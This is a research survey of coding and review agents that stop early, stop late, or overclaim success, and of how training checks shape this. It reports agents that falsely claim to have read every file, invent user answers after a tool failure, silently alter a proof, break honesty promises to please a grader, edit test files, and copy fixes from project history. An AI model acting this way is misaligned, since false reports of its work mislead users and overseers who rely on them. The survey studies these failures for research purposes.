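There is much more evidence about when trained agents stop and what they report than about why. Tests of these agents show the behaviour, but not which part of their training is responsible for it.

### Reviews that leave files unopened

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench from five file-review tasks. The agent audits the security of a billing service, reviews a cloud infrastructure configuration, decides whether a payments service is ready for release, checks 240 mathematical proofs, or plans a software team's next round of work from its backlog. Each task has at least 100 files and ends with a one-page brief. The prompt also asks the agent to report how it scoped its review.

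The tasks are long but feasible, with no broken tools or missing files. Each task's files also fit within the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) of every proprietary model in the study, so a lack of room doesn't explain why an agent using one of these models would skip files.

Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own coding tools, and four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs in total.

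To measure coverage, Smyth and colleagues identified lines of text that appear in only one file. A file counts as opened if at least one of its unique lines appeared in the output of a tool call, made either by the agent or by a subagent to which it gave part of the work. Seeing the file's name isn't enough. The measure is still generous. Of the runs that opened every file by this definition, 17.8% had read less than half of the unique lines.

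A judge model then received the agent's final message, its saved report and a list of the files the agent had and hadn't opened. The judge only had to compare the report with the list, which is easier than working out what the agent did, as Advani's judges had to.

The judge records an explicit false claim if the agent says it read certain files in full, never opened at least one of them, and discloses nothing that would excuse the gap. If the report neither makes such a claim nor mentions the gap, the judge records an omission. For example, if an agent opened only 180 of 240 proofs, "I read all 240 proofs" would be a false claim, and a brief on the proofs that never mentions the other 60 would be an omission.

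| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | n/a | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, admitted the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, didn't mention the gap | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, claimed full coverage | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. Of those runs, 80.4% were misleading, counting both omissions and false claims. That share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

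Counting only explicit claims would change the ranking of the models considerably. Grok-4.6 claimed to have read everything in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest share of any model, but it didn't mention the gap in another 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or made the false claim.

The last column of the table concerns defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, such as a backup job that reports success while it silently fails. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file (58.2% compared with 32.4%). Skipped reading explains much of this gap, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they hadn't. But the groups also had different mixes of tasks. Agents more often admitted an incomplete review in the proof task, where defects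 were harder to detect, which helps explain why the group that admitted it missed the most. The task mix may also account for part of the 1.8-fold difference.

An agent can open a file without checking it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it corrected the faulty step when restating it, didn't mention the change, and reported that it had checked the argument line by line.

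In a further experiment, six of the models either had to use subagents for substantial parts of the review or had to do all the work themselves. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, while the misleading share of those reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Even so, the number of misleading reviews fell from about 276 to 183, because far fewer reviews were incomplete.

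These rates are for demanding reviews, not agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues chose large, deeply nested collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

### Stopping with work still open

Agents also stop too early on tasks where they have to act rather than read. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent called "finish" with required work still open. Only 3% of the runs that ended this way had no operations, so the agents had usually started the work. Another 219 incomplete runs reached the limit on actions.

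Two reviewers then labelled the agents' closing summaries without knowing the results. They found 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, and 233 of those (32%) came from runs that hadn't reached every required outcome. The 32% is the share of completion claims that were false, whereas OverclaimBench's 80.4% is the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading. An agent that rarely claims completion could do badly on the first measure and well on the second.

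Some agents check their work before stopping, but check too little. *Terminal-World* (2026) describes a task in which an agent has to fix a document's layout by replacing words with synonyms from a supplied list. The agent substituted arbitrary shorter words instead. It confirmed that the layout warnings had disappeared, declared the task complete, and reported that its replacements came from the list. Checking the warnings was a real test of the layout, but it didn't test whether the replacements came from the list.

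Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes a similar pattern, seen while training and evaluating large agents. An agent would guess in its reasoning which tests the evaluation was likely to run, write a couple of easy tests of its own, and declare the task done as soon as they passed. Its work left edge cases uncovered and didn't meet the real requirement. The agent didn't tamper with any test or write the expected answers into its code, so monitoring for cheating would not have caught this behavior.

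Fu's account is a practitioner's observation, without published figures for how often this happened. The *FeatureArc* agents likewise stopped when their own tests passed, often while the hidden tests were still failing, but that result doesn't show they were guessing what a grader would look for. Fu also reports that the problem tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable. However, Smyth and colleagues found that within both the Claude and the GPT families, more capable models were about as likely as weaker ones to misreport an incomplete review.

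### What happens in real use

Severe misreporting appears to be much less common in real coding sessions. A judge model flagged severe overselling of success in 1.8% of 8,600 transcripts from these sessions. "Severe" meant that the behaviour was blatant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into a live product.

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about product decisions and record the answers. The question tool was broken and returned a blank answer all sixteen times. After each blank, the agent claimed the user had made a specific choice, and it saved a full list of these invented decisions for other agents to follow. The user then asked why there had been no questions and where the answers had come from.

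The 1.8% isn't comparable with OverclaimBench's 80.4%. It is a share of all sessions, including those in which the agent finished its work, and excludes milder cases, whereas the 80.4% is a share of incomplete reviews only and includes mild cases. OverclaimBench's figure would be 54.6% as a share of all 1,140 runs. The tasks also differ. Users bring whatever they are working on, while Smyth and colleagues designed OverclaimBench's tasks to make thorough work tedious.

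The two judges also worked with different evidence. The session judge had no list of what the agent had skipped, and it was told to treat doubtful cases as not severe. It could often catch an agent that falsely claimed to have run tests, but omissions are harder to find because the judge has to check the whole transcript. The true rate of misleading reports in those sessions is therefore probably higher than 1.8%, though it isn't clear by how much.

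Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions. Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes it identified, not of all sessions.

Developers have also reported the behaviour in their own models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, which describe its tests of each model. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Fu cites an earlier example, Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which uses "agentic laziness" to describe models that stop too soon, give incomplete answers or cut corners. These reports confirm that the behaviour isn't limited to outside benchmarks, but they don't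 show how common it is.

### Correct patches and late stops

Agents also do the opposite and keep working after they have solved the task. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved each agent's patch after every step of its attempt and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on every distinct version. The agent never saw the results, so the measurement couldn't influence it. If *F* is the first step at which the patch passes and *S* is the step at which the agent stops, then

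termination lag = *S* − *F*

An agent that first has a passing patch at step 30 and stops at step 48 has a lag of 18 steps. The main results come from two open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified and a similar multilingual benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | First correct patch (step) | Lag (steps) | Lag as share of attempt | Correct patches lost by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 30 | 16 | 35% | 1% |
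| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 34 | 18 | 37% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 38 | 57 | 60% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 50 | 56 | 54% | 8% |

The first three columns of numbers are medians over attempts that ended successfully. Commercial models showed the same pattern on Verified, with a median lag of 10 steps (54% of the attempt) for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 6 steps (36%) for GPT-6 Luna.

Agents spent 48% to 63% of the extra steps on verification, such as running tests, and most of the rest on reading files and searching the code. Further changes to the source code were usually rare, but in 1% to 8% of the runs that had reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and submitted a patch that failed. In other runs, including 31% of Laguna's runs on the multilingual benchmark, the agent broke the patch and then repaired it.

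The 1% to 8% is a share of only the runs that reached a correct patch. Qwen3-Coder solved 22.3% of the multilingual tasks, which implies that it reached a correct patch in about 24% of its runs and later broke it in about 2% of all runs. In the remaining runs, roughly three quarters of the total, no version of the patch ever passed, so breaking a correct patch accounts for only a small part of this agent's failures.

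"Correct" here also means that the patch passed the benchmark's tests, which can accept wrong patches. If an agent's first patch passes but ignores an option that used to work, the agent may find and fix this during the lag. The measure doesn't distinguish this useful work from needless checking. Even when the patch is correct, some verification is sensible because the agent can't see the hidden tests.

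### How early and late stopping can coexist

Termination lag occurs only in runs that reached a correct patch, while a premature stop leaves required work undone. The two findings therefore mostly describe different attempts, so the same agent can stop late on tasks it solves and early on tasks it fails.

The same stopping rule can make an agent stop too late on one task and too early on another. Suppose an agent always makes an edit, writes three tests based on its own interpretation of the issue, and submits once all three pass. On an easy task, the first edit is right, so all the testing that follows counts as lag. On a harder task, the edit fixes only the reported case. The agent's tests also cover only that case, so they pass, and the agent submits unfinished work after the same number of steps. The rule depends on the agent's confidence in the patch, which is the same on both tasks.

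The Termination Lag results fit this explanation. In Qwen3-Coder's runs on Verified that reached a correct patch, the first edit was correct 82% of the time, yet the agent usually kept checking. But the results don't prove the explanation, because they don't show how long the agent tested its work when the patch was wrong.

*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested embodied agents, which carry out tasks in a physical or simulated environment. Between 65% and 88% of each model's false reports of success came when it had made no progress towards the goal. In other attempts, the agent reached the goal but ran out of steps without reporting that the task was done. Correct reports came within about one or two steps of reaching the goal.

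Late stopping is still evidence against the simple account that training has taught agents to do as little as possible. In the stopping inequality, the gain from further work is zero once the work is finished, since *f* then equals *a*. An agent that could detect this and was penalized for each step would submit immediately. These agents continue, either because they can't detect that they have finished or because their training didn't penalize extra steps.

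A general instruction to work longer, or to stop sooner, will therefore fix one error but make the other worse. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tried making web agents work longer, using Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model. Each time the agent declared a task complete, they prompted it to think again, and it changed its action about a quarter of the time. In one case it realised that it had only found the right address on a page, when the task was to change it. The success rate rose from about 23% to at least 28%. But repeated prompts also led the agent to replace correct answers with wrong ones, and its performance on map tasks fell.

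### Evidence that rewards cause false claims

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward work that looks complete without reliably distinguishing it from work that is. If a grader rates a report that admits a gap below one that claims full coverage, training discourages honesty. They didn't test this explanation, and the models they studied differ in too many ways for the results to show whether it is correct.

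The most direct support comes from OpenAI's explanation of why its reasoning model o3 sometimes made false claims about its own actions. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed these claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI can inspect its own graders and training records, so its explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but it explains the behaviour after the fact. A direct test would train the same model twice, changing only the grader.

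*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence on reward-seeking, which it defines as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can learn a habit that happens to earn reward, such as stopping early, without any notion of a grader.

The difficulty is that a reward-seeking model and an honest one behave the same way as long as the grader rewards honesty. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader:

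1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards task completion while OpenAI's leadership values honesty.
2. They generated a second set in which these preferences were reversed.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
4. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model could complete the work only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

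If the copies behave differently, the model's beliefs about the grader must be affecting its choice. The tests used an early and a late version of o3 from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
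| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was considerably more sensitive to the grader. On coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the models also became more likely to follow the grader's preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership. Their preferences between other parties changed little, so they hadn't just become more responsive to any authority in the documents.

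The 87% was also close to the late version's rate before it read any of the documents. This suggests that the late version already behaved as if it believed the grader preferred completion, although Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more prominent in general.

Højmark and colleagues also tested copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. These copies shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. Training that rewards cheating on flawed checks can therefore make a model more responsive to graders in general.

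This evidence bears only indirectly on premature claims of success. The o3 experiment didn't compare a weak check with a strong one, and the model chose whether to break a promise, not when to stop. The late version was also an intermediate product without safety training. The results support Fu's explanation that agents work towards a grader they have guessed at, but don't show that Fu's agents were doing this.

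A smaller experiment with DeepSeek v4 Pro comes closer to a false declaration of success. The model had to speed up a dashboard without changing how it looked, and to mark the work as ready only if it succeeded. The automatic test for speed and appearance was out of service. In only 2 of 77 attempts, the model met the speed target by changing the display, noted that no test would catch this, and marked the work as ready anyway. Researchers reran one of these attempts many times from just before the decision. The false declarations disappeared when they inserted a notice that the test was working again, while a notice that it was still out of service had little effect. Being told that the test worked clearly influenced the model's decision in that attempt.

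### Other causes

Smyth and colleagues' second explanation, goal misgeneralization, is that a false claim can come from training in which every check was accurate. Suppose all the training tasks were short enough that the agent always did the work it reported. Reporting completion and completing the work then earned the same rewards, so the agent could have learned either goal. The difference would appear only later, on a task as tedious as reading 519 documents. If this explanation is right, the training records would contain no unfinished work that earned a reward, whereas they would contain plenty if weak checks were the cause.

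**Short episodes** during training can directly teach agents to stop early. Shen and colleagues trained agents with different step limits, having the model imitate only successful attempts. With a limit of 5 steps, the agent learned quickly, but then its performance declined. When later tested with a limit of 30 steps, it often stopped too soon.

Most of these tasks need around 6 steps. With a limit of 5, the agent can only imitate successes that end by the fifth step, so it never trains on an example in which a longer search succeeds. This would happen even if the check made no mistakes.

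Raising the limit wasn't enough to solve the problem. In a larger experiment on live websites, an untrained agent succeeded on 55.8% of tasks. Training with a fixed limit of 10 steps raised this to 59.1%, while a limit of 30 lowered it to 45.2% because the agent drifted into aimless exploration. Starting at 10 and gradually raising the limit to 30 worked best, at 64.8%. The agent trained with the limit of 10 took fewer steps as training went on. However, a judge model selected the successful attempts used for training, and it was right only 88.9% of the time when compared with WebArena's own evaluator. The training examples may therefore have included unfinished work, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of short episodes from that of a weak check.

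*BABA-Bench* identifies **limited ability** as the main reason its agents failed to finish. They mostly fell short because they didn't find a route to the required outcomes. When given a working route, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 91.5% of cases, up from 29.8%, and Muse Spark 1.2 passed 97.2%, up from 44.0%. An agent that tended to stop early would presumably have gained much less from directions. Reducing the models' reasoning effort lowered their pass rates to 10.6% and 17.0%, respectively.

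Limited ability explains less in OverclaimBench, where many of the gaps in the agents' reviews came from how they approached the work. The agents could open any file, and requiring them to use subagents raised the average share of files opened from 86.9% to 97.3%. For Claude Opus 5, this requirement cut the number of incomplete reviews from 28 to 6 out of 100.

**Imitation data** may teach a model to stop early and claim success even before reinforcement learning begins. Developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of completed tasks first. If most of those examples end with a passing test and a confident summary, the model may learn to end its own attempts the same way, whether or not the test covers the task. Fu reports that better examples greatly reduce early stopping, as does a crude loop that forces the agent to continue, but again gives no figures.

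Imitation and weak checks can also combine. For example, Lyu, Zhao and Qin added answer patterns to their model's fine-tuning data, and reinforcement learning then amplified some of them.

The causes of stopping early may also differ from the causes of claiming success. An agent that can't find a way to complete its task has a good reason to stop, but not to report success. One of Shen and colleagues' trained agents had to find a GitHub repository from 2022. It found one from 2021, noted in its reasoning that the date didn't meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway. Better checking by the agent wouldn't have helped, because it had already recognised the failure.

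Training may be able to change how an agent reports its work without changing the work itself. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents tasks they couldn't complete, such as downloading an unavailable file. Many agents created a file themselves and reported success. GPT-5 also often created a substitute, but it consistently stated that the file was synthetic. The paper attributes GPT-5's better results on some of these tasks to measures against deception that OpenAI built into the model.

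## Stronger tests and held-out checks

If weak tests teach agents to stop early, changing only the tests should change what the agents learn. Two teams have run this experiment on coding agents. One found a clear gain in solve rates and the other found no detectable change, but neither reported when the agents stopped.

### A gain from stronger tests

Liu and colleagues had an agent strengthen the tests for the 5,351 tasks in which a wrong patch had received full reward. The agent could add only requirements that followed from the issue or from the project's established public behaviour, which ruled out tests that depended on internal functions or on the wording of the gold patch. The new tests also had to pass with the gold patch and fail on the old code.

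For doccmd, the agent added four tests. The most important one checks that the program processes a file type the user has configured and skips a default type the user has excluded. The shortcut that always searched for the two default types had earned full reward before this change and earned none after it.

The procedure produced 4,909 stronger test suites, with an average of 4.4 new tests per task. In some tasks the agent only tightened existing tests. In 114 tasks the added tests never became part of the reward, so the change may have had no effect there.

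Liu and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the strengthened tests. The copy trained with the strengthened tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified at step 200. The other never got above 55.5% through step 350 and trailed at every checkpoint they compared.

By step 250, the copy with the better score had mastered 29.0% of its training tasks, compared with 40.9% for the other copy. A task counted as mastered once all eight attempts in a group passed, and it was then dropped from training. Stronger tests should lower this figure because they reject some attempts that used to pass. Liu and colleagues treat the gap of about 12 points as an estimate of false mastery. The estimate can only be rough because the two copies learned from different rewards and wrote different patches.

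The second copy may also have improved partly because the strengthened tests left it more tasks to learn from. Tasks that counted as mastered were permanently removed from training, and with the original tests, eight wrong patches could be enough to remove one.

### New tests with no detectable effect

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 512 tasks, with three runs that used only the existing tests and three that also used new ones. They built 493 new tests for 143 of the tasks from their counterexamples, which are short programs that expose damage to existing features.

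On those 143 tasks, the reward was about 13 points lower with the new tests. That would happen even if the agent behaved as before, because the new tests reject patches that the old ones accept. To measure this effect, the researchers regraded patches from two of the old-test runs with the new tests, which lowered the reward by 13.2 and 14.5 points. By this estimate, the agent had barely adapted to the new tests, since training on them had made it only 0.4 or 1.8 points more likely to pass them, depending on the run used for comparison.

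Scores on other tasks didn't change detectably either. On the 397 SWE-bench Verified tasks in the final comparison, agents trained on either set of tests averaged 62.6%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, the average was 57.3% with the new tests and 56.2% without them. That difference depends on one run that scored 61.6%. Without the third run from each group, the agents trained on the new tests did about 0.9 points worse.

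These scores can't show whether the agents wrote fewer wrong patches, because some wrong patches also pass the benchmarks' own tests. An agent that stopped breaking untested features could get the same score as before.

### Why the results may differ

| | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
| Tasks with changed tests | nearly all of 4,889 | 143 of 512 |
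| What the new tests look for | shortcuts and partial fixes | damage to existing features |
| False positives caught | not measured | about 25% |
| Length of training | at least 350 steps | 80 steps |
| Runs with each set of tests | 1 | 3 |

The studies differed greatly in coverage. Zhang and colleagues examined 300 passing patches from training and confirmed 87 as false positives. The new tests rejected a quarter of these 87. About half were on tasks without new tests, and the new tests missed the rest. Liu and colleagues used only tasks they had found to be loose, which should make any benefit easier to detect. The gain would probably be smaller on a typical collection, where perhaps a third of the tasks are loose.

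The amount of training also differed. Each run by Zhang and colleagues included about 360 groups of attempts at the 143 tasks. If Liu and colleagues used the batch size of their main runs, their agent had made about 3,200 groups of attempts with strengthened tests by step 200.

The kind of error a test catches matters most for premature claims of success. Tests that reject partial fixes give an agent a reason to finish the requested feature, while tests of existing features don't. A partial fix may also reflect a habit the agent carries from task to task, such as handling only the reported case. Breaking one option in pandas is a more specific error, and learning to avoid it may not help on other tasks.

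Both results are less certain because they come from few runs. In related experiments, Liu and colleagues found that differences below about 2 points were within the normal spread between runs. Their gap at step 200 was at least 3.6 points. The lead also held at every checkpoint, although checkpoints from a single run aren't independent. The spread among Zhang and colleagues' runs gives a rough 95% interval of −2.5 to +2.3 points for the effect on SWE-bench Verified, so a small benefit is still possible. On SWE-bench Pro, the interval is too wide to conclude much.

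The starting model could matter too. The smaller model began at 47.4% on SWE-bench Verified and the larger at 57.2%, so the smaller had more room to improve. But the two teams used different agent programs and slightly different sets of tasks, and neither repeated its experiment with a second model.

Stronger tests seem to help when they cover most of the training tasks and reject incomplete fixes, but the evidence for this comes from a single pair of runs. Zhang and colleagues' result doesn't contradict it, because their tests covered fewer tasks and checked for a different error.

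### What solve rates leave out

Neither paper reports how long the attempts were with each set of tests, how many ended in a submission, or what the agents claimed when they stopped. The results therefore don't show that stronger tests taught agents to stop later or make fewer false claims. An agent can solve more tasks by making a better first edit, without changing how it decides when to stop.

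The benchmark scores in Liu and colleagues also don't depend on whether the agent submits. The tests run either way, so an agent that fixes the bug and then runs out of turns gets the same score as one that fixes it and submits.

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, did measure the length of attempts as they trained a larger coding model. In their run with OpenHands, an existing agent program, the average attempt grew from 46.6 turns to 83.1, and the share of attempts in which the agent reread a file after changing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%. The agent seemed to work more carefully, but these increases can't be attributed to the quality of the check because there was no matching run with weaker tests.

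The agent also wasted some of the extra turns repeating itself. On a fixed set of 500 validation tasks, the share of attempts that used up their budget this way rose from 1.6% to 5.4%, while the share of tasks solved rose from 63.8% to 68.6%.

To find out whether stronger tests change when an agent stops, researchers would have to record when it stopped in each run, whether the work was complete by then, and what the agent claimed. Liu and colleagues' paired runs would be well suited to this.

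### Requiring an explicit submission

Developers can also change which ways of ending an attempt earn a reward. Liu and colleagues give no reward to an attempt that ends without an explicit submission. The agent must submit with one exact command, and a malformed tool call immediately ends the attempt with no reward.

They introduced this rule to keep training stable and tested it on 160 tasks that the model could already solve some of the time. They trained on these tasks for many epochs, or passes through the set, to see whether the model would keep what it had learned.

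| Training recipe | Result on the 160 tasks |
|---|---|
| Existing public recipe | rose to about 70%, then collapsed by epoch 11 |
| With the submission rule | levelled off at 74.5%, then began to collapse at epoch 42 |
| With a check of the raw text of tool calls as well | stayed around 80% without collapsing |
| With fixes to the training system as well | averaged 95.8% over epochs 200–230 |

The rule delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of requiring a submission, because the same change also ended attempts that contained malformed or repeated tool calls.

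The paper reports the submission rate for only one run, which used another public recipe. At one point in that run, the share of attempts that ended in a submission fell from 96% to 61%, and the average reward fell to 36.2%. It recovered within two updates. Training can evidently disrupt submission, at least briefly.

An agent earns nothing if it reaches the limit before submitting, and it has no separate action for reporting failure, so the rule also favours submitting unfinished work near the limit. How early this pressure starts depends on the tests. In the earlier example, where the check accepts unfinished work 80% of the time, a 9% risk of reaching the limit was enough to make stopping the better choice. If the check accepts unfinished work only 5% of the time, that risk has to exceed 90%. Stronger tests therefore remove most of the pressure to submit early, but not at the very end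 of an attempt.

Du and colleagues instead let an attempt that reaches its turn or token limit keep whatever result the tests give it. The agent then has no reason to rush its submission, but also none to stop on time. They exclude from training any attempt that hit a time limit or in which the environment failed.

Leaving out attempts that hit a limit has had mixed results elsewhere. According to Liu and colleagues, training collapsed with this approach in a project called SWE-Master, which then trained stably by forcing the agent to submit and adjusting the reward according to how it stopped. Another project, SkyRL-Agent, trained successfully while ignoring such attempts. Liu and colleagues don't claim that their own rule will suit every set-up. (In their later runs, they gave invalid submissions a negative reward.)

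### Hidden tests and held-out checks

An agent cannot read hidden tests, but training still optimises against them, so the agent can learn from the reward what they tend to miss.

A held-out check measures the work without affecting the reward. If developers run both checks on the same attempts, they can calculate

false-success gap = share that passes the reward check − share that passes both checks

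For example, if 70% of attempts earn a reward but only 55% also pass the held-out check, then 15% of attempts earn a reward but fail the held-out check.

Zhang and colleagues used their new tests as a held-out check when they regraded patches from the runs that had used the old tests for reward. On the 143 tasks, the new tests rejected about 19% of the patches that had passed the old ones. This share stayed about the same throughout training, so the agent was learning neither to exploit gaps in the old tests nor to avoid them. In the other runs, the new tests determined the reward, so they were ordinary hidden tests, and finding what they missed would have required another check.

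The gap shows only errors that the second check can detect. Zhang and colleagues' new tests missed about three quarters of the false positives in the training sample, so the true share of wrong patches was higher. A held-out check that covers the same six of ten requirements as the reward check would show no gap.

A score on held-out tasks is different from a held-out check. A benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified changes the tasks as well as the tests, so a gap between its score and the training reward can have causes other than false success. In Liu and colleagues' main run on 7,500 curated tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model's benchmark score fell by 8.6 points in the 200 steps after its peak. The training reward fell only slightly over the same steps, so the decline could easily be mistaken for false success.

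The cause turned out to be forgetting. Liu and colleagues had calculated the training reward as

adjusted reward = (*m* + (*D* − *m*) × *r*) ÷ *D*

where *D* is the number of tasks, *m* is the number already retired as mastered, and *r* is the average reward on the rest. The formula counts every retired task as solved. By step 450, 48% of the tasks had left training and *r* was only 0.258, but the adjusted reward was 0.614. Most of that figure came from tasks the model was no longer attempting.

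They then had the model attempt a sample of the retired tasks again. It averaged about 0.95 at step 350 and 0.85 at step 500, so it had learned these tasks and later got worse at them. A 9-billion-parameter model trained the same way showed almost no decline.

A high training reward is not a reliable guide to data quality either. Zhang and colleagues also trained on a set that excluded every task the untrained model never solved. Of the sets they compared, it produced the highest training reward (60.6%) but the smallest average gain on the two benchmarks (0.9 points).

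A held-out score also becomes less independent if developers use it to make choices. Liu and colleagues selected checkpoints and sampling settings by their scores on SWE-bench Verified, so their best results on that benchmark are probably slightly too high. They kept SWE-bench Pro as a separate test. Zhang and colleagues used 100 tasks to select checkpoints and left those tasks out of the final comparison.

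### Protecting the check and auditing passes

Better tests help little if an agent can get the reward without doing the work. Du and colleagues keep the tests out of the agent's environment until grading and undo any changes the agent made to test files. Before adding these safeguards, they found such changes at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%. They also hide the project's later history and restrict network access so that the agent can't look up the original fix.

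In about 2.5% of the inspected tasks, the grading script applied the reference patch before running the tests. An agent could presumably pass such a task without changing anything, so *f* would be close to 1 from the first turn.

These safeguards protect the tests from interference but don't make them cover more. The doccmd shortcut would still pass the original tests, no matter how carefully developers hid them.

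An audit of passing attempts can reveal rewards that the agent didn't earn. Liu and colleagues ran a 27-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Pro 60 times in an ordinary environment and 60 times in a sealed one. In the ordinary environment it passed 39 times, but in 19 of those attempts it had found the answer instead of working it out. In the sealed environment it passed 30 times, and the audit found no such cases. Passes fell by only 9, which suggests that the model could have solved some of those 19 tasks without finding the answers, though chance may also have played a part.

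A copied fix can be correct and complete, so an unearned pass isn't necessarily a false positive. An audit for premature success has to check whether the work is finished, rather than whether the pass was earned. Zhang and colleagues came closer to this when they reviewed 300 passing patches, but they could confirm only damage to existing features and left 116 patches undetermined.

Unearned passes still show how far a shortcut can spread. In a run without the safeguards, Liu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model that could look through the project's later history. It did so in about 5% of its attempts at step 10, and 99% by step 200. This shortcut worked on many tasks. Submitting as soon as a few easy tests pass would too, and that habit could plausibly spread in the same way if the check keeps rewarding it.

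Safeguards can fail unnoticed. The step that removes the later history continues even if part of it fails, so that it never interrupts an attempt. Liu and colleagues therefore check afterwards that the history is gone. Through this check, they found that an earlier run had gone 240 steps without the protection.

### Testing a check before training

Developers can find some of these faults without training a model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses fuzzing, which means feeding a program many altered inputs to see where it goes wrong. The procedure takes a task with a known answer, generates several kinds of wrong responses, and runs each one through both the original check and a stricter version. Any response that only the original check accepts points to a possible fault.

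One experiment covered tool calls, such as an instruction to schedule a meeting. Ray started with a deliberately weak check and added one requirement at a time.

| What the check required | Wrong calls accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| All the required fields are present | 437 |
| The tool is also the right one | 374 |
| The values are also right | 187 |
| There are also no extra fields | 124 |
| No field also appears twice | 62 |
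| The response also contains nothing but the call | 0 |

Checking the values made the largest difference. A check that only tests whether a field exists has the same weakness as a status flag.

Ray also had a simple search program choose among ready-made answers to arithmetic problems based on their reward. With the weak check, the average reward reached 0.967, but only 15.4% of the answers met the stricter standard. With the strict check, the average reward was lower, at 0.762, but 76.2% of the answers met that standard.

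These experiments used small, artificial tasks, and Ray deliberately put the faults in the weak checks, so the rates don't show how common such faults are in practice. A result of zero means only that the strict check accepted none of the wrong responses in that set.

A developer could apply the same idea to unfinished work by taking a reference solution, removing one requirement at a time and checking whether each incomplete version still passes. Liu and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this when they wrote wrong patches to find loose tests. After their training runs, they also began to require that a strengthened suite reject a shortcut the original had accepted. They had applied this requirement to only 20 tasks, so it doesn't show how well the suites used in training reject shortcuts.

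### The price of strictness

A stricter check can reject more correct work as well as more unfinished work, lowering both *a* and *f*. Suppose stronger tests lower *f* from 0.8 to 0.3 and *a* from 0.95 to 0.75. The difference between them grows from 0.15 to 0.45, so the agent has more reason to finish. If another change lowers *f* from 0.3 to 0.2 but *a* from 0.95 to 0.6, the difference shrinks from 0.65 to 0.4, so the agent has less reason to finish even though the check accepts less unfinished work.

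A stricter check doesn't always reject more correct answers. Ray compared two existing ways to check mathematical answers. Both accepted all 40 correct answers, but the more lenient one also accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, while the stricter one accepted none. However, the stricter one could interpret only 76% of the responses, compared with 90% for the lenient one, so it might have rejected some correct answers for their format if the test had included a wider range of them.

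Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by limiting what the new tests could require. However, their final check used only the gold patch and the old code, so it didn't measure how often the new tests reject a correct patch written differently.

Zhang and colleagues were more cautious, so their tests covered less. They kept a new test only if it accepted every passing patch that they hadn't confirmed as a false positive. They also required at least one such patch besides the gold patch, and 81 tasks with known false positives got no new tests, mostly because they had no such patch. In a task from pydantic, a Python library for checking data, five of the seven passing patches were false positives. The researchers built five tests but discarded four because those tests rejected patches on which the two model families disagreed. The remaining test caught only one of the five false positives.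 Across all the hardened tasks, both families judged 96.1% of the rejected patches incorrect, so the tests probably rejected little correct work.

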